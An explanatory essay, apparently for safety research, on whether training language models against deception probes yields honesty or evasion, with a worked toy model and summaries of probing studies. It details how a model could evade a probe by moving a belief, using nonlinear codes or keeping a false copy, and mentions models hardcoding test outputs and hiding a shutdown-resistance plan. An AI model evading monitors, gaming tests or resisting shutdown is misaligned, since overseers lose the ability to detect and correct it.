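# Is honesty simpler than hiding a belief from a probe? The arguments from representational cost

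## Beliefs, probes and what it means to train against a probe

A probe is a small classifier that uses a neural network's internal activity to estimate something about the network, such as whether it takes a statement to be true or whether the answer it is writing is deceptive. Researchers build probes to monitor large language models because a model's internal activity may contain evidence of a lie that is missing from its text. Some also train the model until the probe stops detecting deception. This could make the model honest, but it could also leave the model dishonest and change only what the probe measures, which is why part of the AI safety community calls the practice "the most forbidden technique". In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda (2026) finds the taboo odd and thinks it would be a mistake for the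 field to leave the question unstudied.

Which result training produces may depend on how much each one requires of the network. One argument is that honesty should be simpler. Later layers can use a belief only if it stays easy to read, so a model that hides a belief but still uses it has to distort the belief or keep a second copy. The rival argument is that hiding a belief may take very little change, because the probe reads only one direction out of thousands.

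### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. The length of this list is the layer's width d, which is in the thousands for a large model. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers share one running activation per token, called the residual stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the stream as a communication channel that each component reads from and adds its result to. After the last layer, the stream determines the probabilities of the next token. Because components add to the stream, whatever one layer writes stays available to later layers, and to a monitor, until something cancels it.

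A list of d numbers is also a point in a space of d dimensions, and many properties of a text correspond to directions in that space. Researchers dispute how many. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong claim, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak one, that they represent some that way. The strong claim has counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. A linear probe's accuracy also depends on which feature it is trained to detect. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes were only 62–75% accurate at telling black discs from white, but reached 99% at telling the current player's discs from the opponent's.

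### Fitting and scoring a probe

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation h by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant: s(h) = v·h + c. The weights v define a direction, and the score s measures how far along it the activation lies. Researchers fit v and c to labelled examples. The simplest method sets v to the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts v and c until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The two methods can give different directions on the same data. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that the direction along which activations change with a concept need not be the best direction for detecting it.

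Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) applied the procedure to Llama-3.3-70B in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They gave the model the same true sentence twice, once after telling it to pretend to be an honest person and once after telling it to pretend to be a dishonest one. They recorded the residual stream after layer 22 of 80, leaving out the last five tokens so that the sentence could still have ended either way, and fitted a logistic regression to tell the two conditions apart. They scored each new answer by averaging the probe's score over the answer's tokens.

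One measure of how well a probe works is its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three deceptive answers (the positive cases) the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest answers the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the nine ways to pair a deceptive answer with an honest one, the deceptive answer scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. A value near 0 means the ranking is almost perfectly backwards, which can be corrected by flipping the sign of the score.

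A working monitor also needs a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of deceptive answers that score above it. At a threshold of 0.65, the probe catches two of the three deceptive answers (67%) with no false alarms. Subtracting 0.5 from all six scores keeps their order, so the AUROC is still 0.89, but no score reaches the threshold and the true positive rate drops to zero. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999, and with the threshold set to give 1% false alarms on ordinary chat, their probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses. When they read the model's activations two layers later, the true positive rate on concealed insider trading fell to nearly zero, although the scores still separated deceptive from honest answers fairly well.

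### Belief, deception and use

Deciding what a model believes is harder than fitting a classifier. For questions of representational cost, it is enough to define a belief as information about the world that the model represents and that changes what it computes or does. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes stricter criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across domains, and use. To test for beliefs in experiments, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, credit a model with a belief if the context contains clear evidence for it, if the model asserts it once they remove an incentive to say otherwise, or if the model's training required it to learn the fact. These tests can still give the wrong label. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a prompt telling a model to adopt another identity may change what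 the model believes about itself, in which case its answer is not a lie.

A belief probe reads what the model takes to be true, while a deception probe reads whether the model is being deceptive. It is easy to fit one and mistake it for the other. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) introduces a game in which a model should report a secret bit to an ally and its opposite to a rival. The true bit and the prescribed answer always coincide in conversations with allies, so a probe fitted on those alone could be reading either. On a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to lie to every rival, such a probe scored an AUROC of 0.006 as a truth detector, while a probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same held-out activations. The activations therefore still contained the true bit, even though the first probe's score made it look as if the model had suppressed it.

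What deception probes detect is also ambiguous. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that the probe detects intent rather than content, because the honest and dishonest examples in the instruction-pair recipe contain identical sentences, and that the intent it detects depends on the instruction. On one set of questions where pressure pushed the model to contradict known facts, their baseline probe scored 0.374, while a probe built from instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697.

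Neither kind of probe shows that the model uses the information the probe decodes. Later layers may ignore a property even when a probe decodes it with high accuracy, a standard caution that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) repeats. In an example from Fel and colleagues, a model that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender without basing its score on it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarises one check, amnesic probing, which deletes the information and measures whether the model's behaviour changes. Probe accuracy turned out to be a poor predictor of whether it did. A model can drop or scramble unused information without penalty, so any claim that hiding a belief has a representational cost applies only to beliefs the model uses.

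### A small model

A few symbols make the options concrete. The following model is a constructed illustration, not a published one. A layer of width d holds the activation

h = a b u + r

where b is +1 if the model takes some statement to be true and −1 if it takes it to be false; u is the direction, of length 1, along which the layer writes this belief; a is the strength of the writing; and r is everything else in the activation, which the model treats as unrelated to b. A probe with direction v, also of length 1, and no constant gives the score

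v·h = a b (u·v) + v·r

where u·v is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. Further up, k later components each read the belief by taking a weighted sum of their own, w₁·h to w_k·h. One of them produces the answer y. An honest model answers y = b and a lying one y = −b. Both answers depend on b, because a model cannot reliably state the opposite of the truth without the truth. The other components use b for whatever else hangs on it, such as choosing the next action.

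If v·r behaves like Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the probe's AUROC is Φ(√2 · a (u·v)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a = 2σ, the AUROC is 0.998 when u and v are aligned, 0.92 when they are 60 degrees apart, 0.69 at 80 degrees, and 0.5, or chance, at a right angle. These figures are calculated from the small model, not measured, but they suggest that the direction representing a belief has to rotate far before a good probe stops detecting the belief.

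With a belief probe, an overseer compares the score with the answer and penalises disagreement, for instance with a penalty of max(0, 1 − y v·h). With a deception probe, b stands for "this answer is deceptive" and the overseer penalises high scores directly. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026) uses a penalty of max(0, 1 + s), where s is the score. A score of 2 gives a penalty of 3, a score of −0.5 gives a penalty of 0.5, and a score of −1 or below gives no penalty.

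### How the probe enters training

The probe's score can serve as a reward. The model writes several answers, the probe scores each one, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. A close variant uses the scores to label one of two answers as preferred. Either way, the training signal is about which text the model produces.

Alternatively, training can send gradients through the probe. It then computes how the penalty would change if each activation changed, and adjusts the weights accordingly. In the small model, the penalty for a lie has derivative −y v with respect to h, so training pushes h along v towards the value stated in the lie. This push changes the answer only through the effect of the new h on later computation.

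Fel and colleagues write the full update as a sum of these two terms. They note that dropping the gradient through the probe does not freeze the activations, which still drift as the weights change. A developer can make the score independent of the trained model's activations by having a frozen copy of the original model read the text and supply the score. The probe can stay fixed or be refit as the model changes. Libon and colleagues compare frozen probes with probes refit after every update. In both cases they add a KL penalty, which penalizes the model during training for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model, here the starting model.

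### What training can produce

The table lists six outcomes in terms of the small model. The original probe is the one fitted before training. A refitted probe is a new probe of the same kind, fitted to the trained model with correct labels.

| Outcome | What changes | Original probe | Refitted linear probe | Flexible probe, same layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | y becomes b | reads b, which matches the answer | reads b | reads b |
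| Moving the belief | the layer writes b along a new direction, at right angles to v | guesses | reads b | reads b |
| Nonlinear code | the layer writes b only in combination with another feature | guesses | guesses | reads b |
| Second copy | the true b serves the k components; a false value lies along v | reads the false value, which matches the lie | reads b | reads b |
| Losing the belief | a falls to zero | guesses | guesses | guesses |
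| Changed wording | the text changes; the belief stays along u | reads b, but the new text raises no alarm | reads b | reads b |

Four of these can count as evasion: moving the belief, the nonlinear code, the second copy and changed wording. In evasion, the model stays dishonest but the probe no longer detects the dishonesty. The term does not imply intent, but Fel and colleagues prefer "circumvention" for changes in the representation because they do not want to attribute motives to a gradient.

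In the nonlinear code, the least intuitive entry, the layer writes c along one direction and the product bc along another, where c is some other feature that is +1 or −1 at random. When b is +1, the activation is at (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and when b is −1, it is at (1, −1) or (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two pairs, but multiplying the coordinates recovers b exactly. Moving the belief and keeping a second copy also have different effects when an overseer compares a belief probe with the answer. Moving the belief only brings the average score to zero, while a false copy makes the probe agree with the lie.

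A model can change its wording without a new encoding. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes target statements the model believes to be false, so if it switches to true but misleading statements, those fall outside their definition. Wording can also change in ways that are neither honest nor harmful. After training against a harmfulness probe, one of Libon and colleagues' models answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, a "bomb dish".

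### Three meanings of cost

"Cost" can mean capacity, which is the directions and parameters a solution occupies. A layer of width d has only d mutually orthogonal directions, and a second copy of a belief uses one that could have carried something else. Moving a belief to a new direction frees the old one, so it uses no extra capacity.

It can also mean the amount of change from the starting point, in weights or in outputs. Moving a belief now counts as a change, since the layer has to write it differently and later components may have to read it differently. A KL penalty measures only changes in output, so it doesn't penalize a model that rearranges its activations but keeps its text the same.

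A third quantity is how quickly training finds a solution, which can be slow even when the solution is small and close by. In a toy network, Fel and colleagues blocked the direction that carried an unwanted feature, and the network immediately began to represent the feature along another direction that already fed into the output. A nonlinear code developed far more slowly, because the network had to learn a decoder for it almost from scratch.

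If a model still uses b and gains by misreporting it, the question is whether training it to report honestly (y = b) takes less capacity, change or time than any way to keep lying and still pass the probe.

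## The case that honesty is cheaper: a belief in use has to stay readable

Suppose a model has learned to lie about some statement, and a developer starts to penalise it whenever a probe picks up the lie. The argument that honesty is the cheapest response has five steps, and the support for them comes from different authors:

1. The model needs the belief b for its task, even if the task is to lie.
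2. Later components read the residual stream through linear maps: each takes weighted sums of the numbers in the activation.
3. The belief must therefore lie along a direction that those weighted sums share, where some linear probe can read it.
4. Hiding b from linear probes then takes extra machinery. The model has to distort b and build a decoder for whatever still uses it, or keep b and write a false copy beside it.
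5. Reporting b takes no extra machinery, because the model already has a readout for it.

The small model illustrates the last step. A liar's answering component computes y = −b from the weighted sum w₁·h. Reversing the sign of w₁ makes the answer honest without changing h, so the other k − 1 components are unaffected. If the model lies only when lying benefits it, its answer is y = bz, where z is −1 in those cases and +1 otherwise. Honesty is then simpler than what the model already does, because the model can stop using z.

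The weak point is the move from step 2 to step 3, from linear reading to a shared direction.

### The Invariant Subspace Necessity theorem

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the transformer's architecture forces this move. They assume that every layer adds its output to the residual stream, that the model applies the same parameters in every context, and that two kinds of component act on the stream as linear maps. One is the OV circuit, the part of attention that carries information from one token to another. The other is the unembedding, the matrix that turns the last activation into a score for each possible next token.

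Their theorem concerns what they call communicable features. A feature f assigns a value to every context c, and it is communicable if it meets two conditions. Different contexts must be able to share a value, as "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower" do. And a linear interface with matrix W must be able to read the value, which means that some fixed list of weights φ satisfies

φ·(W h(c)) = g(f(c))

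for every context, where g turns the feature's values into numbers. (g has to give different values different numbers. Otherwise φ = 0 would make every feature communicable.) The theorem states that for any such feature there is a subspace, the same in all contexts, that holds everything in the activation that is relevant to f.

To prove the theorem, let w = Wᵀφ, so the interface's reading is w·h(c). If f has the same value in two contexts, the two readings are equal, so w·(h(c₁) − h(c₂)) = 0 and the activations can differ only at right angles to w. Each activation splits into a part along w, which determines the reading, and a part at right angles to w, which doesn't affect it. Since w depends on the interface and the feature but not on the context, the line along w is the subspace described in the theorem. For a feature with two values, such as b, one direction is enough.

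Real transformers complicate this, because components read the stream only after a normalisation step that subtracts the mean of the activation's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. This step is not linear, since the standard deviation varies with the context. Saurez and colleagues show that it does little harm, because it maps a feature's direction to another fixed direction and multiplies the feature's strength by a positive number, which does not change the sign of b. The one exception is a direction whose entries are all equal, which the subtraction removes.

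The problem is that the definition's second condition already describes a linear probe, the one with weights Wᵀφ. So the theorem shows that a feature has a fixed direction if it is stored in a form that a linear interface can read, but it doesn't show whether a model has to store any particular belief in that form.

For a model that lies selectively, the gap matters even at the last layer, where the assumption of a linear reader is safest. The unembedding has to read the answer, y = bz, from the last activation, so that activation must contain y along some direction, but it need not contain b or z separately. If the model is honest, y equals b, so the belief is readable too. If it always lies, b is readable with the sign reversed. If it lies some of the time, the architecture guarantees only that a probe can read the answer the model is about to give.

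### A network with a nonlinear reader

To test their account, Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, replacing its linear unembedding with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small nonlinear network. They also trained a linear probe on the same activations, without letting its errors influence the transformer. The MLP reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems and the linear probe about 20%. Guessing among the 97 possible answers would give about 1%, so the probe recovered some of the information the network was using but missed most of it.

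In some runs with other random seeds, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, as transformers that learn modular arithmetic often do. The linear probe also succeeded in those runs, and only in those. So with a nonlinear reader, training produced a linearly readable code in some runs but not in others. A linear reader needs a linearly readable code, because a linear unembedding with 95% accuracy would itself be a linear probe with 95% accuracy.

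This is a problem for the honesty argument, because every ordinary transformer has many nonlinear readers. About half its components are MLP layers, which take weighted sums of the stream and compute nonlinear functions of them. Linear probes do no better than chance at reading b from the nonlinear code made of c and bc, but an MLP layer can recover b by combining several weighted sums of the two. Attention also has a nonlinear part, the step that selects which earlier tokens to draw on, and Saurez and colleagues exclude it from their claim. Even the linear part of attention doesn't prevent a belief from staying hidden, since it can copy c and bc to another token without decoding them.

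A weaker version of step 3 still holds. If a component's output must contain b along a direction, and only a linear map lies between its input and its output, then the input also contains b along a direction. This applies to anything that contributes b directly to the output scores. It doesn't apply to a belief that only MLP layers use, so whether such a belief is encoded linearly depends on whether training favors a linear code.

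Language models seem to share directions across contexts for many ordinary features. Saurez and colleagues used the activation for a class name such as "France", with no further training, as a direction for classifying descriptions that leave the name out. In Llama 3 8B, this picked the right country out of five 83% of the time and the right class of animal out of six 84% of the time, but the right emotion out of six only 52% of the time. In the much smaller GPT-2, accuracy on animals was 25%. These results are for the best single attention head in each case, so they somewhat overstate how well the method works.

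### Why many uses of one belief help the case

The argument gets stronger as k, the number of components that use b, grows. Suppose each component computes a weighted sum equal to b plus an error from the other features it needs, and that these errors are independent with a standard deviation of 2. If k = 1, the component's weights make a poor linear probe, with an AUROC of 0.76. If k = 20, an overseer could average the twenty sets of weights. The average is also a single set of weights, so it is still a linear probe, but most of the error cancels. The error's standard deviation falls to 2/√20, or about 0.45, and the AUROC rises to 0.999. Both AUROCs are calculated from the small model, and the second is too high if the components share their other inputs, because their errors then cancel less.

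*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) proves a general result of this kind. A network receives noisy observations of D hidden quantities, scrambled by a nonlinear function, and answers several yes-or-no questions at once, each about which side of a boundary the quantities lie on. If there are at least D questions, their boundaries point in enough different directions to span the space, and the network gives the correct probability for each answer, then its internal state must contain the best available estimate of all D quantities. If the network also computes its answers by passing weighted sums through an S-shaped function, as is usual, a linear probe can recover a close approximation of that estimate.

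This is because, when the evidence is noisy, the probability a network assigns to an answer shows how far it has placed the hidden point from the boundary. A network that assigns 99% probability has placed the point far away, and one that assigns 55% has placed it close. Enough distances from different boundaries determine the point, much as distances from two walls determine a spot on a floor. Without noise, the answers show only which side of each boundary the point is on, and the guarantee no longer holds.

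In the small model, b might be one of ten facts that every component mixes together in its own proportions. One component gives one equation in ten unknowns, which is not enough to isolate b, but twenty components give twenty equations, which ordinary least squares solves. The solution for b is linear in h because each reading is. Real networks make errors on their tasks, but Vafidis and colleagues show that if those errors are independent, the error in the recovered estimate shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of tasks, as in the averaging example.

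Their experiments support the threshold. They trained recurrent networks and GPT-2-style transformers on questions about hidden quantities that a fixed random network had scrambled. With two hidden quantities, they fitted a linear probe on three quadrants of the space and tested it on the fourth. In the recurrent networks, it explained a median of 96% of the variance. Probes did badly when there were fewer tasks than hidden quantities. Transformers did almost perfectly once the two numbers were equal, while recurrent networks often needed more tasks. *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations* (2023) finds the same threshold for networks that predict numbers through linear outputs. These networks are guaranteed to recover the hidden quantities, up to a linear map, if there are at least as many independent tasks as hidden dimensions.

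There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this to a language model. The theorem assumes linear readers with a squashing function at the end, so it doesn't cover a belief that only MLP layers use. It also requires the tasks to constrain the representation at the same time. Vafidis and colleagues note that networks which do one task at a time, depending on context, typically lack codes of this kind. A language model may use a belief to answer a question in one conversation and to choose an action in another, rather than for twenty tasks at once. A belief's importance also affects how strongly a network represents it. In *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (2024), the best code gives each hidden quantity its own direction, but when training data are limited it gives little variance to quantities that carry little information about the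 tasks. In the small model, this corresponds to a small a, which gives any probe a weaker signal.

The number of uses, k, also affects how much decoding a nonlinear code requires. If k = 1, the model needs one decoder. If k = 20, it can build a decoder into each of the twenty components. Or one component can decode b and write the result back to the stream for the other nineteen. This needs only one decoder, but b is then linearly readable from that layer onwards, and an overseer who probes a later layer will find it. Honesty requires one changed readout whether k is 1 or 20.

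### What training tends to produce

Training may not find a code even if its representational cost is low. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study how linear directions develop as a network learns. Their basic example has two features, shape and colour. They measure α, the cosine of the angle between the direction from circles to squares among red objects and the corresponding direction among blue objects. If α = 1, a single direction represents shape whatever the colour. If α is lower, a probe fitted on red objects makes more mistakes on blue ones. Yang and colleagues review earlier proofs that α reaches 1 in simplified settings, either after long training or at the best possible solution.

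Yang and colleagues obtain an exact formula for a two-layer linear network at the end of training:

α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

Here ν is the strength of the product of shape and colour relative to shape alone, in the inputs (νₓ) and in the targets the network learns to produce (ν_y). If either contains no product term, α is 1. This product also makes the code with c and bc nonlinear.

The formula also lets us compare a belief that is used once with one that is used twenty times. Let b replace shape, and let z, which marks when lying is rewarded, replace colour. Of the k targets, one is the answer, bz, and the other k − 1 are b itself, so ν_y = 1/(k − 1). Suppose the inputs contain b and bz equally strongly, so that νₓ = 1. With k = 20, α is 0.63, and a probe for b fitted on honest conversations transfers imperfectly to dishonest ones. With k = 1, the only target is the product,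 so ν_y is infinite and α goes to −1. The direction for b then reverses between honest and dishonest contexts, meaning that the network represents its answer and not its belief. This applies a result about linear networks to an invented case, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

Alignment also depends on training conditions. In the linear theory, small starting weights bring α close to 1 and keep it there for a long time, and deeper networks end with a higher α if the targets are more consistently linear than the inputs. Yang and colleagues prove that two common types of nonlinearity can weaken alignment but never strengthen it, and they saw the same effect in Gemma 4 E2B, one of Google's open models. They recorded the final residual stream for 18 pairings, such as English and Spanish words for the same thing, then replaced the nonlinear function in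 the preceding MLP layer with one that passes its input through unchanged. Alignment improved for all 18, but probe accuracy on new cases rose by only about one percentage point on average. Training favours shared directions, but in practice it often stops short of perfect alignment. In an image network that Yang and colleagues trained on coloured shapes, α levelled off well below 1.

### Features that are not single directions

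Researchers have found that many real features lie along directions, but some do not. Lee and colleagues' list of those that do includes sentiment, the latitude and longitude of places and, more relevant here, truthfulness and honesty in Llama 2 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The exceptions include months of the year and days of the week, which lie on circles, and the numbers in two-digit addition, which lie on a spiral.

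Only some of these exceptions count against step 3. Circular features are linearly readable, because a straight line can separate any one of seven points on a circle from the other six, so a linear probe for "is it Monday?" would still work. Concentric codes are a stronger objection, because no flat boundary can separate an inner shell from the outer one around it. Researchers have found such a code for token position, but in a recurrent network rather than a transformer.

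Factual recall is the case closest to a belief. For relations that come up often in the training data, such as a country and its capital, a linear map can take the model's activation for the country to its representation of the capital. For rarer pairings, such as a company and its chief executive, researchers have not found such a map, even where the model had learned the relation well. A model can evidently learn a fact and retrieve it nonlinearly. That is different from encoding "this statement is true" nonlinearly, but it suggests that the honesty argument is stronger for familiar facts than for obscure ones.

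The proofs that Lee and colleagues review also don't match the experiments well. They apply only to the last layer, where a linear unembedding reads the activation, but experiments usually find the clearest linear representations in the middle layers and have found several nonlinear ones in the last. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fitted their deception probe after layer 22 of 80, which the proofs don't cover. One early explanation for this pattern is that networks tend to store information where later components can retrieve it easily. The honesty argument rests on the same premise, which Lee and colleagues regard as largely speculative.

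### How much can a model disguise without harming itself?

If a belief in use doesn't have to stay readable, whether a model learns to hide it depends on how far the model can disguise the relevant feature before damaging its own thinking, and on how strongly training rewards the behaviour that depends on that feature. For example, a model may have a strong incentive to keep a plan to resist shutdown, because being switched off would stop it from reaching almost any goal. If a linear probe detects only a by-product of the plan, the model can lose the by-product and keep the plan. A probe that detects structure the model's reasoning depends on is much harder to evade, especially if it is used early in training, before the bad behaviour has become useful. Anyone who wants to train against a probe therefore needs a reason to think that the features it detects will survive training better than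 the misbehaviour will.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, thinks that this reason is almost always missing for language models. He allows that interpretability might become good enough to detect any problematic thought, but calls that a long shot. He defends a different design, modelled on the brain, in which beliefs and desires sit in separate parts of the system. Prediction trains the beliefs, and reward trains only the desires. The probe reads the beliefs but affects only the reward, so no gradient pushes the beliefs to become harder to read.

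In February 2026 Byrnes added a correction saying that if the system already has a deceptive plan that the probe misses, or stumbles on one by chance, the reward will reinforce it. The system could also reach such a plan step by step if the intermediate steps are rewarded too. He still considers the design much less obviously doomed than ordinary training against a probe, because the beliefs form a "web of constraints" that the reward cannot rewrite directly. This is close to the argument from many uses, but a large difference is that separate learning rules protect the web in Byrnes's design. In a language model the same weights hold beliefs and behaviour, and training that sends gradients through the probe adjusts all of them at once. A belief is then protected only because changing it would break its other uses.

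One reader replied to Byrnes with a proposal that relies on that cost. If training refits the probe on the model's current activations at every step, and computes gradients through the refitting, the model can't evade the probe by shifting its representations, because the probe shifts with them. The model could then evade it only by using a nonlinear code. The reader doubted that training would often find one, because the loss landscape towards it looked nearly flat and the model would have to develop the necessary internal structure from scratch.

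Another reader suggested that the brain's own check on beliefs about other people is hard to evade because those beliefs are useful for so much else. Byrnes answered that this usefulness doesn't matter, because a system that evades the check keeps all its accurate beliefs and can still use them, but the check no longer detects them. Having many uses can keep a belief readable to some linear probe, but not necessarily to the one being used. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) reviews an experiment that shows this difference. After a model had learned to cheat on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected outputs, the AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, while a new linear probe fitted to the cheating itself scored 1.00.

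## The case that evasion is cheaper: a probe reads only one direction

Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes the standard warning about training against probes and similar detectors, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave in 2022. Yudkowsky warned that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts favours aligned thoughts but also unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz turned this into a rule that developers should train a model on its outputs and never on what an interpretability technique reveals about how it produced them, because they need that technique to detect misbehaviour.

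The warning identifies two effects but not which is larger. People who expect evasion to dominate usually argue that it is faster to learn. Deception or cheating in a large model probably depends on circuits in many layers, which take a lot of training to change, while the probe's score depends on one direction at one layer. Gradient descent makes whatever change lowers the penalty fastest, and turning a single representation away from that direction lowers it almost immediately.

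This argument applies to training that sends gradients through the probe. If the probe's score is used only as a reward, training can favour honesty, at least at first. Suppose a model cheats in 16 of 32 attempts and the probe catches 95% of the cheating. About 17 attempts pass, and 16 of those are honest, so training mostly reinforces honest behaviour. A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* still thought rewards were the more dangerous option. They guessed that gradients through a probe will mostly just stop that probe from working, while a model trained by reward may learn to think in ways that other probes miss too.

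### Some probe can read it, but perhaps not this one

A model only has to evade the probe in use, which may detect far less than the best linear probe could, even before the model is trained against it.

Natarajan and colleagues measured how large this gap can be. On ten deception datasets, their standard probe for Gemma-2-9B had an average AUROC of 0.689. New linear probes, each fitted to examples from one dataset, reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Choosing the best of their prompt-based probes separately for each dataset raised the average only to 0.797. Some of the near-perfect scores may come from quirks of a dataset, since a probe can succeed by detecting something that correlates with its target. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of word frequency standing in for part of speech. But the activations clearly separated honest from deceptive answers in ways the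 standard probe missed.

Two probes can be equally accurate in one setting and give nearly opposite results in another. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B different instructions for the game with allies and rivals, without changing its weights. A probe fitted under one set of instructions and a probe carried over from another were both perfectly accurate on held-out conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals, their AUROCs for the true bit were 0.080 and 0.986. An overseer who had tested the probes only on allies could not have known which one to use.

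### What it takes to move a belief

The small model shows how much has to change for a belief to escape a probe. The formulas and figures here are derived from that model and are not measurements. The layer writes b through a weight matrix, and the part of the matrix that carries b has the form a u mᵀ, where the weights m pick b out of the layer's internal numbers. To write b along a new direction u′, training has to add

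a (u′ − u) mᵀ

to the matrix. This is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, so it has rank one, the lowest rank that any change can have. Each later component then needs a correction. Component i used to receive a b (wᵢ·u) from the belief, and it will receive the same amount again if training adds

(wᵢ·u − wᵢ·u′) u′

to its weights. If a component takes several weighted sums at once, its correction is also a rank-one matrix. As long as nothing else in the activation lies along u′, all k components compute exactly what they did before. Neither a KL penalty nor a lack of spare directions discourages the move.

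At a width of 4,096, a square weight matrix has 16.8 million entries, but 8,191 numbers are enough to specify a rank-one change to it. Almost any new direction would evade the probe, because a random one typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with the probe's direction v, which would reduce the AUROC from 0.998 to 0.52 if a = 2σ. If another feature already lies along the new direction u′, the model can swap the two features' directions, but then every component that writes or reads either feature needs a correction.

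Honesty can be a small change too. A model that always lies becomes honest if training subtracts 2(w₁·u)u from w₁, which reverses how the answering component reads b. One way to compare this with evasion is to add up the squared changes to the weights. Suppose that a = 1, that m has length 1, and that every component has wᵢ·u = 1 and wᵢ·u′ = 0. The total for honesty is then 4. Evading the probe by moving the belief adds 2 for the writer and 1 for each of the k readers, for a total of 2 + k. Evasion is the smaller change if k = 1 and the two are equal if k = 2, but if k = 20 the total for evasion is 22. By this simple measure, honesty is the smaller change for a belief with many uses.

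The count assumes that a single readout produces all the lies. If n separate circuits each make the model lie in a different kind of situation, honesty may need about n changes, but moving the belief still needs only k + 1. This is the small model's version of the argument about speed. The more circuits cause lying, the fewer changes evasion needs relative to honesty.

The count also assumes that the probe reads the same direction as the components. If it doesn't, evasion becomes much simpler. The layer can remove only the part of the signal along v by writing b along u − (u·v)v. Components that read along u still receive a share 1 − (u·v)² of the signal without any correction, and the layer can restore the rest by writing more strongly.

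| Angle between u and v | Probe's AUROC before the change (a = 2σ) | Signal left for the readers | Increase in strength that restores it | Squared change to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.993 | 25% | 4 times | 3 |
| 45° | 0.977 | 50% | 2 times | 1 |
| 60° | 0.92 | 75% | 1.33 times | 0.33 |
| 80° | 0.69 | 97% | 1.03 times | 0.03 |

In every row, the probe's accuracy falls to chance. The cost of evasion doesn't depend on k, because only the writer changes. It is below the cost of honesty, which is 4, whenever the angle is more than about 27 degrees, and a probe at that angle still has an AUROC of 0.994. The exact threshold depends on the units chosen for a, m and the readers, but a probe can have an excellent AUROC without being well aligned with what the model uses.

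Probes may often be that far out of line. In four of the models that Jayabahu trained by reward, the directions of the probe fitted on allies and the probe fitted on both audiences were 54 to 58 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.53 to 0.59). If such a model uses a single direction for the true bit, at least one of the two probes must be about 27 degrees or more away from it.

### Information a model encodes but doesn't use

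If no later component uses a signal, k is zero and the model can drop the signal without any correction. Researchers use amnesic probing, the deletion test described earlier, to look for such signals.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced the test in *Amnesic Probing* (2020), using BERT, an early Google language model. They fitted a linear classifier for a grammatical property and removed the directions it used from the activations. They repeated this on what was left until no classifier beat guessing the most common label. BERT then had to identify words from the altered activations of its last layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT identified 94% of words correctly.

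| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Directions removed | Words correct afterwards | Words correct after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could read phrase boundaries well, yet removing them did no harm. The earlier finding that probe accuracy is a poor predictor of the damage from removing a property comes from the same study, which covers only six properties. The result also depends on the layer. When BERT had to guess hidden words, removing phrase boundaries from the middle layers did some damage, so the model probably uses them there and only carries them along afterwards. If a probe reads a layer after the model last uses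 a belief, evading it would not harm the model's performance, even if the belief was essential earlier.

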